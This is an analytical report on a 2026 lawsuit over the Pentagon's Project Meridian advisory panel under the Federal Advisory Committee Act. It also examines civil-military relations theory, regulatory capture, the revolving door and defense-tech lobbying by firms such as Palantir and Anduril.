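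According to the complaint, conflicts of interest make these breaches worse. FACA does not bar members with a financial stake, so this argument mainly supports the claim that the membership is unbalanced. Even if the groups won on every point, DoD could file a charter, add a few critics and keep Musk and Luckey, subject to the ethics laws.

Rob Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, says the members will "predictably recommend" much more spending on the weapons they make. He may well be right, but nobody can check until the report appears.

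### The Pentagon's answer

DoD says that the study belongs to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for long-term technical work that the government funds but does not staff. On 2 October MITRE announced that it had a commission to lead Meridian, and it named Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as co-directors. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), DoD says that a MITRE center will manage the study and write the final report. A DoD spokesperson told NPR before the lawsuit that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied conflict-of-interest safeguards.

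The public does not know what those safeguards are. MITRE could, for example, keep Luckey out of discussions about drones, or it could only ask him to declare his interests, which are already widely known. Anduril and Musk's SpaceXAI did not answer NPR's questions about possible conflicts.

DoD also would not say whether Musk and Luckey are contractors or special government employees, as most advisory board members are. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, does not cover ordinary contractors. If the two men work only for MITRE, the main restraint on them is MITRE's own policies and its contract with DoD. Procurement rules have long required centers like MITRE's to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, but the worry here is about the people MITRE is working with, since MITRE itself doesn't build rockets or drones.

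In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO says that DoD is trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service" but that Hegseth's memorandum describes something else.

### What "established or utilized" means

FACA applies to a group that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice. The courts have given "utilized" a much narrower meaning than its ordinary one. The Pentagon is clearly utilizing Meridian in the ordinary sense, since it asked for the study and will read the report.

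The leading case is *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), which Public Citizen lost. For decades a committee of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, had privately rated candidates for federal judgeships at the Justice Department's request. Justice William Brennan, writing for five members of the Supreme Court, conceded that the department used the committee in the everyday sense of the word. But he called "utilize" a "woolly verb" and noted that, under a literal reading, a president visiting an American Legion post would break the law by asking the veterans there for their views on a military question unless they had a charter.

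Brennan looked instead at why Congress had added the word. He concluded that it was meant to cover committees that a government-linked body, such as the National Academy of Sciences, sets up on an agency's behalf. The bar association had formed and funded its own committee, so FACA did not apply. Three other justices reached the same result for a different reason. They thought the law's wording covered the committee, but that applying the law to it would interfere with the president's constitutional power to choose judges.

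The next year the federal appeals court in Washington, whose rulings bind the judge in the Meridian case, applied this reasoning to a contractor. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a trade newsletter wanted access to a food safety panel. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of scientific societies to advise it, and the federation had assembled the panel. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, wrote that the agency had neither established nor utilized the panel, because the federation had chosen the members and controlled their work. The court relied partly on a 1972 congressional report, which said FACA did not apply to organizations with "contractual relationships" with agencies. The court later described the test for "utilized" as "actual management or control" by the government.

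In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999) the agency was more involved. The Environmental Protection Agency paid a consulting company to convene outside scientists to review its work on whether benzene causes cancer. The agency came up with the idea for the panel, set its questions and had a say in who might sit on it. The court still held that FACA did not apply, because the company made the final selection and ran the meeting. An agency may therefore order a panel and influence it considerably without "establishing" it under FACA.

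The academy, by contrast, lost its case in 1997, when the same court held that FACA covered its committee on the care of laboratory animals. Congress responded within the year by exempting the academy from FACA and giving it lighter transparency requirements, but it did not exempt MITRE.

### The suits over the Department of Government Efficiency

Musk's previous government role raised a similar question. In November 2024, President-elect Donald Trump announced that Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy would lead a Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which would advise the government "from outside of Government" on cutting spending and regulation. As described, DOGE looked very much like an advisory committee. Several groups, including Public Citizen and CREW, sued under FACA on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office.

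The same day, Trump signed an order that put DOGE inside the government. The order renamed an existing White House technology office and told agencies to set up DOGE teams of federal employees. The government could then argue that DOGE was not an outside group and did more than advise. Much of the later litigation concerned other laws, such as those on public records and personal data.

If DOGE avoided FACA, it did so by bringing its people into the government, but the Pentagon's argument about Meridian depends on keeping the panel outside it. Making Musk and Luckey temporary officials would not exempt the panel from FACA, because the 2020 ruling on the National Security Commission on AI held that the law covers panels of such appointees.

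### Applying the test to Meridian

| | *Food Chemical News* | *Byrd* | Project Meridian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted a panel? | The contractor | The agency | Hegseth |
| Who chose the members? | The contractor | The contractor, with input from the agency | Hegseth announced the leaders; who selected the members is disputed |
| Who ran the work? | The contractor | The contractor | MITRE, according to DoD |
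| Did FACA apply? | No | No | Undecided |

DoD's case is strongest on how the study operates. If MITRE sets the agenda, runs the meetings, decides what the evidence supports and writes the report, DoD does not manage or control the panel, even though it chose the subject and the deadline, as any customer hiring a consultant would. Hegseth's memorandum provided from the start for Michael to commission the project through a partner organization, though it didn't name one, so DoD did not invent this arrangement after the lawsuit. DoD also has a practical argument. Agencies hire thousands of contractors who consult outside experts, and few of those consultations could go ahead if each needed a charter and a public notice.

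The groups' strongest argument is about how the panel began. A committee falls under FACA if the agency established it, even if someone else runs it afterwards. Hegseth announced the three leaders on 30 September, and they met that day. MITRE did not announce its role until two days later. In *Byrd*, the contractor chose the panel after the agency made suggestions, but here the defense secretary seems to have chosen the people and then brought in a contractor. Michael's role also supports the claim that DoD controls the work, although "overseeing" could mean only reading monthly updates or could extend to rewriting the conclusions.

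DoD could reply that announcing a person is different from appointing them. MITRE may have been under contract, and may have agreed to the co-directors, well before the speech. The contract, the letters of appointment and any emails about who proposed Musk would largely settle this point, and DoD and MITRE hold them all.

The groups have another argument, based on Brennan's example of the academy. MITRE is a private company, but its research centers exist because federal agencies sponsor them, which makes them closer to the government than a consulting firm that bids for work. A judge might see them as the kind of quasi-public body Brennan had in mind. But the appeals court has read that category narrowly, so this argument is weaker than the one about who formed the panel.

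DoD might also invoke the exception for individual opinions, arguing that the members give their views separately to MITRE, which alone produces the advice. But the three co-directors are supposed to lead the study, so it is hard to see them as only sources for it.

The public facts favor the groups on "established" and DoD on "utilized", and the groups need to win on only one. Still, no appeals court in Washington has applied FACA to a private contractor's panel on facts like these, and the evidence about MITRE's early role could change this assessment. A ruling for DoD would also affect other studies, because a secretary could then choose a panel, hand it to a contractor and avoid every duty in the Act.

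### What the court could order

The groups rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. They want the judge to cancel Hegseth's memorandum, halt the study until it complies with FACA, and stop DoD from accepting or acting on the study's recommendations in the meantime.

On 16 November they filed a motion asking the court to act faster and to make DoD preserve all of Meridian's records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). They sought faster action because the government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, which would leave only a few weeks before the panel's deadline. No ruling had appeared in news reports by early December.

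Judges have halted committees before. In the policing case, Judge Bates ordered the commission to stop work until it complied with FACA. A month later he let the Justice Department publish the commission's report, provided it carried a notice about the violation. Judges less often bar an agency from using a report. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld an order that stopped the Interior Department from relying on a panel's findings about an endangered fish, but the appeals court in Washington has called such an order a last resort.

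A ban on using Meridian's advice would also be difficult to enforce. Hegseth and Michael could read the public report, and a later decision to buy more drones would not have to mention it. An order to open the records would be easier to enforce, and the records could show whether Musk and Luckey took part in discussions of their own products and who first suggested them as leaders.

The lawsuit could continue even if the panel finishes on time. In *Byrd*, the benzene panel had already completed its review, but the court still decided the case because a ruling that the agency had broken the law could help Daniel Byrd, the consultant who sued, challenge the benzene panel's conclusions.

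## What the cases show: outside expertise, civilian control and regulatory capture

Whatever the court decides about Project Meridian, it will not settle whether the Pentagon should take so much advice from companies that sell to it. Scholars have approached that question in two ways. Those who study civilian control ask how elected and appointed civilians can keep the final say over the armed forces when officers know far more about war. Outside advisers can help by giving civilians a second source of knowledge. Those who study regulatory capture ask how an industry turns public decisions to its own benefit, and they see obvious reason to distrust advisers with a stake in that industry.

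### Civilians who know less than their officers

Senior officers and defense officials hold most of the technical knowledge about the armed forces. Bland (1999) points out in *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations* that they also carry out the government's policies, which gives them room to interpret them. Their advice may also be self-interested. Wood (2026) argues in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* that service chiefs can be expected to seek bigger budgets for their own services. The Army, for example, would recommend artillery and infantry for destroying a target even if a cruise missile could do it more cheaply.

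The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the most influential answer to this problem in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under his model of "objective control", civilians decide when and why to use force, officers plan and run the operations with little interference, and in return the officers stay out of politics. American officers still learn their role largely in these terms, according to *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020). Huntington contrasted this with "subjective control", which *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak 2020) summarizes as making the military in the image of society. He distrusted subjective control partly because "society" tends to mean whichever civilian group has the most power at the time.

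The sociologist Morris Janowitz disagreed in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought officers needed political awareness and many of the values of the society they served, because war and peace were becoming hard to tell apart. Detachment 201, the Army Reserve unit for technology executives, resembles subjective control on a small scale. Janowitz might have welcomed civilians in uniform more readily than Huntington would have, but the unit's seven members come from similar companies and are a narrow sample of society.

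Objective control works only if people can tell military questions from political ones. Brooks opens with the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, in which General Stanley McChrystal pressed for many more troops. He later described himself as a "technician" who needed the troops for his operation, and regarded the war itself as the civilians' responsibility. Military AI makes the line even harder to find. Engineers can measure how often a targeting program mistakes a truck for a tank, but how many such mistakes are acceptable is a political question.

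### Feaver's model of working and shirking

The political scientist Peter Feaver thought professionalism was not enough to explain why officers obey, and his book *Armed Servants* (2003) borrowed a model from economics. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, sets out the model in detail. Civilians are the principal, like an employer, and the military is the agent, like an employee. The military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences, however energetically. Shirking includes slanted advice, such as an inflated estimate of what an unwelcome mission would cost. The article compares civilians to a car owner who must ask a mechanic which repairs are needed, even though the mechanic earns more from expensive ones.

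In Feaver's model, officers decide whether to comply by asking how likely civilians are to detect shirking and how likely they are to punish it. The condition can be written as an inequality. The military works if

g < d × p × c

where g is what a service gains by shirking, d is the chance that civilians notice, p is the chance that they punish what they notice, and c is the cost of the punishment to the service. The gain is small when officers and civilians already want the same thing, or when officers would feel dishonored by shirking. This is how Feaver makes room for Huntington's professionalism.

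Suppose the Army wants to keep developing its own software for scheduling repairs, and falsely tells the secretary that no commercial product could do the job. Getting its way is worth 10 units to the Army. If the secretary detects the false claim, there is a 50 percent chance of a budget cut, which the Army values as a loss of 50 units. When the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected punishment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5, less than the 10 units the Army stands to gain, so it has reason to keep making the claim. When the chance of detection is 50 percent, the expected punishment is 12.5, and the Army does better by telling the truth.

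Civilians can raise the chance of detection through audits and inspections, which Feaver calls "police patrols". They can also rely on third parties that have their own reasons to watch the military, such as journalists, think tanks and rival services, which he calls "fire alarms". Civilians tend to monitor less intrusively when monitoring is expensive, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. Feaver does not assume that civilians know best, writing that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong".

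### The adviser as a third party

An adviser who builds software for a living can alert officials to problems with little effort. The Defense Innovation Board (DIB) saw on a single visit to the air operations center in Qatar that planners were scheduling refueling on a whiteboard. Such an adviser can also tell a secretary whether a program that the Army expects to take five years should take six months.

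That only helps if the adviser is right. Someone who sells commercial software may accuse the Army of shirking even when no product on the market would do the job. If f is the chance of such a false accusation, an honest Army also risks punishment, and its reason to be honest depends on the difference between the two risks:

g < (d − f) × p × c

With d at 50 percent and f at 40 percent, the right-hand side falls to 2.5, below the 5 that the Army faced with no adviser. The numbers are invented, but they show that a sufficiently biased adviser can leave civilians with less control than they would have without one.

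The arrangement is riskier still if the secretary and the generals get their outside advice from the same companies, and the Pentagon has moved in that direction since 2025. Shyam Sankar of Palantir advises Army leaders as a reserve officer, and Theo Wold, also of Palantir, sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary. Palmer Luckey of Anduril co-leads a study for Pete Hegseth, and Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the Army's second-highest civilian post. Nobody has shown that these people coordinate their advice, and the Army says it has kept Sankar away from AI programs. But if a general and a secretary both conclude that autonomous drones should come first, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have been advised by the same companies.

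Advisers are also agents of the civilians who appoint them, and they are harder to discipline than officers. A secretary can dismiss them, but they are mostly unpaid and have no military career to lose. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires open meetings, which let journalists and rival companies monitor advisers and alert officials to problems. Detachment 201 and Project Meridian have held no such meetings.

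Congress also gives the military orders, and it may disagree with the executive. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, describes how the political scientist Deborah Avant amended Feaver's model to treat the two as separate principals. Harnly studied three disputes involving the Air Force and found that disagreement did not reliably give the service more freedom, though many scholars think it does. The wording of the policy also mattered. A service has less freedom if a policy is specific, takes effect soon, lasts and is easy to enforce. Congress's ban on retiring the A-10 attack aircraft had all four qualities.

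By this measure, the AI ethics principles constrained the Pentagon very little. "Appropriate" judgment is vague, the principles set no deadline or penalty, and a later secretary could set them aside. The software pathway that grew out of the DIB's 2019 study was stronger because Congress wrote it into law.

### Why officials appoint advisers

Civilian leaders also use committees to overcome resistance from their own staff. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) examines the campaign contributions of more than 1,000 randomly selected committee members over 21 years. Despite FACA's balance requirement, the committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. The article also covers committees at 16 cabinet-level agencies over two decades. Agency heads were more likely to create and convene committees when the politics of their career staff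 differed from the president's. Democrats therefore relied on them more at the Pentagon, where career staff are relatively conservative. In one case study, the Pentagon's women's advisory committee helped President Clinton's appointees carry out their agenda over the opposition of career staff.

Ash Carter, who created the DIB under a Democratic president, fits this pattern, although his main aim was to change how the Pentagon hired and bought, which has little to do with left and right. Feinstein and Hemel's findings also make it harder to infer a board's influence from the adoption of its advice. If a secretary picks advisers who already agree with him and uses them to win an argument with his own department, a policy that matches their advice may be evidence of his influence on the board.

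### Regulatory capture from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a sentence quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each of a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, so the companies organize and the public doesn't. Capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that all of these conditions apply to AI.

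Capture is also easy to allege. Most people who allege it make no rigorous case about cause and effect, according to Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Brookings' review, *What is regulatory capture?*, describes the book as an attempt to give intellectual weight to a "rather undisciplined political idea". Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* to the book calls the field's weak evidence an "open secret" and stresses that capture varies in degree and kind.

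Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. One favorable decision is therefore not enough. In his own chapter Carpenter sets a standard of proof for anyone who alleges capture, who should provide:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence could refute;
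2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The editors also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good but less than it should. Another contributor, the law professor James Kwak, describes "cultural capture", in which officials may adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its people or move in the same circles, without any bribe or threat.

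### How an industry could capture a buyer

Stigler was writing about regulators, whose job is to restrain an industry. The Pentagon deals with technology companies mostly as a buyer, and a buyer has to talk to sellers, so close contact is weaker evidence of capture there than at a regulator. A captured buyer would purchase things the forces don't need, pay too much, or write requirements that only one firm could meet. It might also give up rights it will need later, such as access to source code.

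One could apply Carpenter's standard to the Pentagon by defining the public interest as buying equipment that meets a real military need at a reasonable price, on terms that let the government test it, control its use and change suppliers. People will disagree about what counts as a real need, but evidence can show that a price was too high or that a requirement excluded every competitor.

The Pentagon also regulates its suppliers through audits, security approvals and tests. If industry captured this part of its work, the rules would be weaker. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, describe changes to the Truth in Negotiations Act that deserve examination. The act makes some contractors certify their cost data so that officials can judge a price when there is little competition. Congress has raised the contract value that triggers this requirement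 from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, while inflation alone would have raised it to about $1 million. Congress has also exempted nontraditional contractors, a class that includes many technology companies.

In January 2025 the DIB made a related proposal to stop auditing fixed-price contracts worth less than $2 million. Congress made a far larger change, and the higher threshold also benefits traditional contractors. There is no evidence that the board caused Congress's change.

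### The cases side by side

| Case | Who appointed the advisers | Openness | Main conflict of interest | What officials adopted | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics principles, 2019–2020 | Defense secretary | Public comments and vote; some closed sessions | Four of twelve voters had company ties | Five principles, with every sentence changed | Technology suppliers in general, slightly |
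| Software buying, 2019–2025 | Defense secretary; Congress ordered the study | Published drafts | Two venture investors and a Google executive among six authors | A software pathway in law; budget pilots | Commercial software firms as a class |
| Google and Project Maven, 2016–2018 | Defense secretary | Private visits to bases | Schmidt chaired both the DIB and Google's parent company | No known advice on the choice of supplier | Google, briefly |
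| Cloud computing, 2017–2022 | Defense secretary | Public vote on general advice; private company meetings | Schmidt's and Medin's ties to Google | One large contract, later canceled, then four suppliers | Four large cloud companies |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Mostly leaders of congressional committees | Closed until a 2020 court ruling, then partly public | Executives of four cloud companies; Schmidt's AI investments | Parts of two defense acts; little of the research money | Nobody clearly |
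| Detachment 201, from 2025 | The Army | Closed | Officers' stakes in suppliers, especially Sankar's in Palantir | No specific decision named | Palantir won Army work, with no link shown |
| Project Meridian, 2026 | Hegseth or MITRE (disputed) | Closed so far | Musk's and Luckey's companies | Report due in January 2027 | Nobody yet |

None of the seven cases meets Carpenter's full standard. Software buying comes closest, because advisers with a stake in the outcome proposed a change, Congress adopted something close to it, and firms like theirs stood to benefit. But there is no proof of harm to the public, and nobody has shown that programs on the new pathway cost more or work worse than other programs. Much of the advice was decades old, and some of it would have taken work away from suppliers.

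The AI ethics principles fail as an example of regulatory capture for a different reason. Government lawyers, not the board, made most of the changes that weakened them. Arms control groups can fairly say that the board should have proposed bans. However, the Pentagon had defended its broad discretion over autonomous weapons since 2012, so the board left an existing policy in place.

On Maven, Schmidt had access and a motive, but there is no evidence that he influenced the choice of Google. There is more evidence in the cloud case, and most of it is against regulatory capture. The inspector general found the requirements and the decision to award the contract to one company reasonable. The later contract with four suppliers was closer to what Google had wanted, but some Pentagon officials had also opposed relying on one company.

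The commission is the hardest case to judge, because people disagree about what serves the public interest. Schmidt openly sought more federal money for AI and boasted of his influence on one bill, which is good evidence that he acted deliberately. But more public research on AI may be what the country needs, and Congress did not provide most of the money. Elizabeth Warren's letter makes a good case that Schmidt's investments looked improper, which is a lesser charge than capture.

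Detachment 201 and Project Meridian cannot be tested yet. The Army has not named a decision that the detachment's executives changed, and Meridian has not reported. For both, the lack of proof of capture is less reassuring than for the DIB, which published drafts, minutes and votes, so outsiders can compare its advice with what officials did. A closed group could fall short of Carpenter's tests for capture simply because outsiders could not see the evidence.

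Cultural capture is harder to rule out. Schmidt's board, the commission and Hegseth's 2026 strategy all treated slow adoption of technology as a grave danger. But Carter held that view before he created the board, and secretaries choose advisers who agree with them, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. Carpenter's standard is meant partly to discourage accusations of cultural capture, which are difficult to refute.

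### China and Ukraine

Competition with China would probably have pushed the Pentagon towards AI whoever sat on its advisory boards. It is a good explanation for the Joint AI Center, which Congress and defense officials had their own reasons to want. But the advisers also promoted competition with China as a reason to adopt AI. For example, according to Toh and Ayoub, Sankar blames red tape for what he sees as the West's failure to deter China. They think such claims have encouraged shortcuts in buying and testing.

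Rivalry with China therefore explains how much the Pentagon spends on AI better than it explains the terms of its purchases. The rivalry could persuade any official to buy more software, but it does not explain why a start-up should be exempt from certifying its costs.

The war in Ukraine matters more for drones, because it helped to inspire the Pentagon's investment in cheap autonomous systems, which Anduril sells. Toh and Ayoub also report that the drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. A buyer that learned only from the suppliers might have missed these problems.

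### The revolving door

Officials who come from a supplier, or leave for one, may have more influence than advisers because they can make decisions and sign orders. The Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as under secretary of the Army in September 2025. He oversees the Army's business operations and buying strategy. According to Toh and Ayoub, he promised to forfeit his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. Nine months after his confirmation, the Army put Anduril in charge of a major part of its new command system. There is no evidence that Obadal took part in that decision, and Anduril had won places on two large Pentagon drone projects in 2024, before he joined the government.

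Dan Driscoll moved the other way, from government to industry. He resigned as Army secretary in September 2026 after clashing with Hegseth, and two months later OpenAI announced that it had hired him as senior counselor for national security modernization. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that in office he had pushed the Pentagon to replace custom-built software with commercial products. That policy helps OpenAI, along with thousands of other firms. An official who hoped for a job in the industry would have reason to favor it, but so would one who thought custom software was slow and expensive. Driscoll had publicly criticized the big traditional contractors since at least May 2025.

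This movement began before the current AI boom. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, left in January 2021 and became an adviser or board member at four federal contractors within six months. One was the AI company Clarifai, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves. OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024.

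Federal conflict-of-interest law requires officials to stay out of matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job, much as if it were their employer. The law is hard to apply to an official who has not approached any company but knows which ones hire. DIB members rarely posed this problem because most of them already had jobs in the industry.

### Lobbying and the growth of Palantir and Anduril

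Companies can also influence the Pentagon more directly, through lobbying. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 spending, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. The largest traditional contractors still spent more, with $11.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $10.6 million for RTX, formerly Raytheon. Relative to defense revenue, however, Palantir spent roughly 30 times as much as Lockheed, although part of Palantir's spending probably went to lobbying about its civilian business.

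Toh and Ayoub measured the two younger companies' growth from procurement records:

| Company | First year above $10 million in defense revenue | Revenue that year | Fiscal 2025 revenue | Median annual growth, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 2011 | $15 million | $903 million | 54% |
| Anduril | 2019 | $27 million | $912 million | 143% |

Anduril was the fastest-growing of the 100 largest defense contractors of 2025, and Palantir was the fifth fastest. But together they earned about $1.8 billion, little more than 2 percent of Lockheed Martin's $76 billion.

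This growth alone is weak evidence that advisers helped. Companies that start small can grow by large percentages, and some companies that nobody has accused of steering the Pentagon's AI policy also grew quickly. The second-fastest grower was Diehl Defence, a German missile maker, at 138 percent a year, and several others in the top ten were construction firms.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Palantir passed $10 million in defense revenue five years before the DIB existed. Anduril passed that mark in 2019, the year its co-founder Trae Stephens helped write the board's software study, but the study came out in May and could hardly have produced much revenue before the fiscal year ended in September. Fiscal 2025 ended less than four months after Sankar became an officer, so the 2025 figures are almost useless for judging the effect of Detachment 201.

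### Whether a seat on a committee wins contracts

No published study seems to test whether companies win more contracts because they have members on federal advisory committees. Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for inappropriate influence within the committees by relating interest-group membership to closed meetings and to who had authorized the committee. The problem was worst in committees that Congress and agencies had created jointly, especially some at the agriculture and commerce departments. The study was correlational and did not measure contracts.

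Other researchers have measured the value of different political connections:

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Corporate Political Activity and Government Contracts* | British firms' meetings with ministers and the defense contracts they won | Firms with more extensive contact won contracts of greater value |
| *Political connections and government contracting* (2024) | Firms with and without political connections, in several countries | Contracts about 40% larger; 88% with high-ranking former military staff, 26% with lower-ranking ones |
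| Emery and Faccio | 12,869 firms and the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs | Firms more likely to win contracts after appointing a regulator who had left the agency within two years |
| Brogaard and colleagues (2016) | Firms that gave money to candidates in close elections | More and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight |

The British study is the closest comparison to the Pentagon's boards because it measures access to decision-makers. *Corporate Political Activity and Government Contracts* corrects for the possibility that firms already close to the government are more likely to lobby, but a minister may still meet a company because it is about to win a contract. A meeting about a firm's own business also differs from a seat on a board whose charter rules out advice on individual purchases.

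The large effect in *Political connections and government contracting* (2024) concerns people who left the armed forces to work for a company. They bring contacts and knowledge of the military that a software executive on the DIB would have to acquire. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio concluded that knowledge was the most likely explanation for their result too. They also found that after firms appointed former regulators, the simpler contracts those firms signed were more likely to be renegotiated, at higher cost. These findings make plausible Levy's complaint that the companies of Detachment 201's executives will profit from what the executives learn inside the Army.

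*Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) has the best design for testing whether political connections help companies win contracts. It compares companies that backed the winners of very close elections with companies that backed the losers. Chance largely decides such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If the winners' backers then get more contracts, their political connections are probably the cause.

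ProMarket reports that firms that lobbied got larger defense contracts after military spending rose unexpectedly following the September 2001 attacks. Research published by the Cato Institute found that companies whose executives had access to the Obama administration lost about 0.8 percent more of their stock market value than similar firms in the three days after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Investors evidently valued access, although they may have been pricing in policy as well as contracts. *All Politics is Local* found that companies gained most from the support of their local politicians. Anduril may be seeking that advantage, since it has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island.

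Neither the 40 percent figure nor any of the others applies to companies with advisers at the Pentagon. Lobbyists, donors and former generals press for particular companies or know particular buyers, while most board members gave general advice in areas where their companies were already strong. Since Carter chose executives of companies that were already successful, researchers comparing companies with and without seats would find a difference in contracts even if the advice had no effect. Brogaard and colleagues get around that problem by using close elections, where the winner is nearly random, but the selection of defense board members is far from random.
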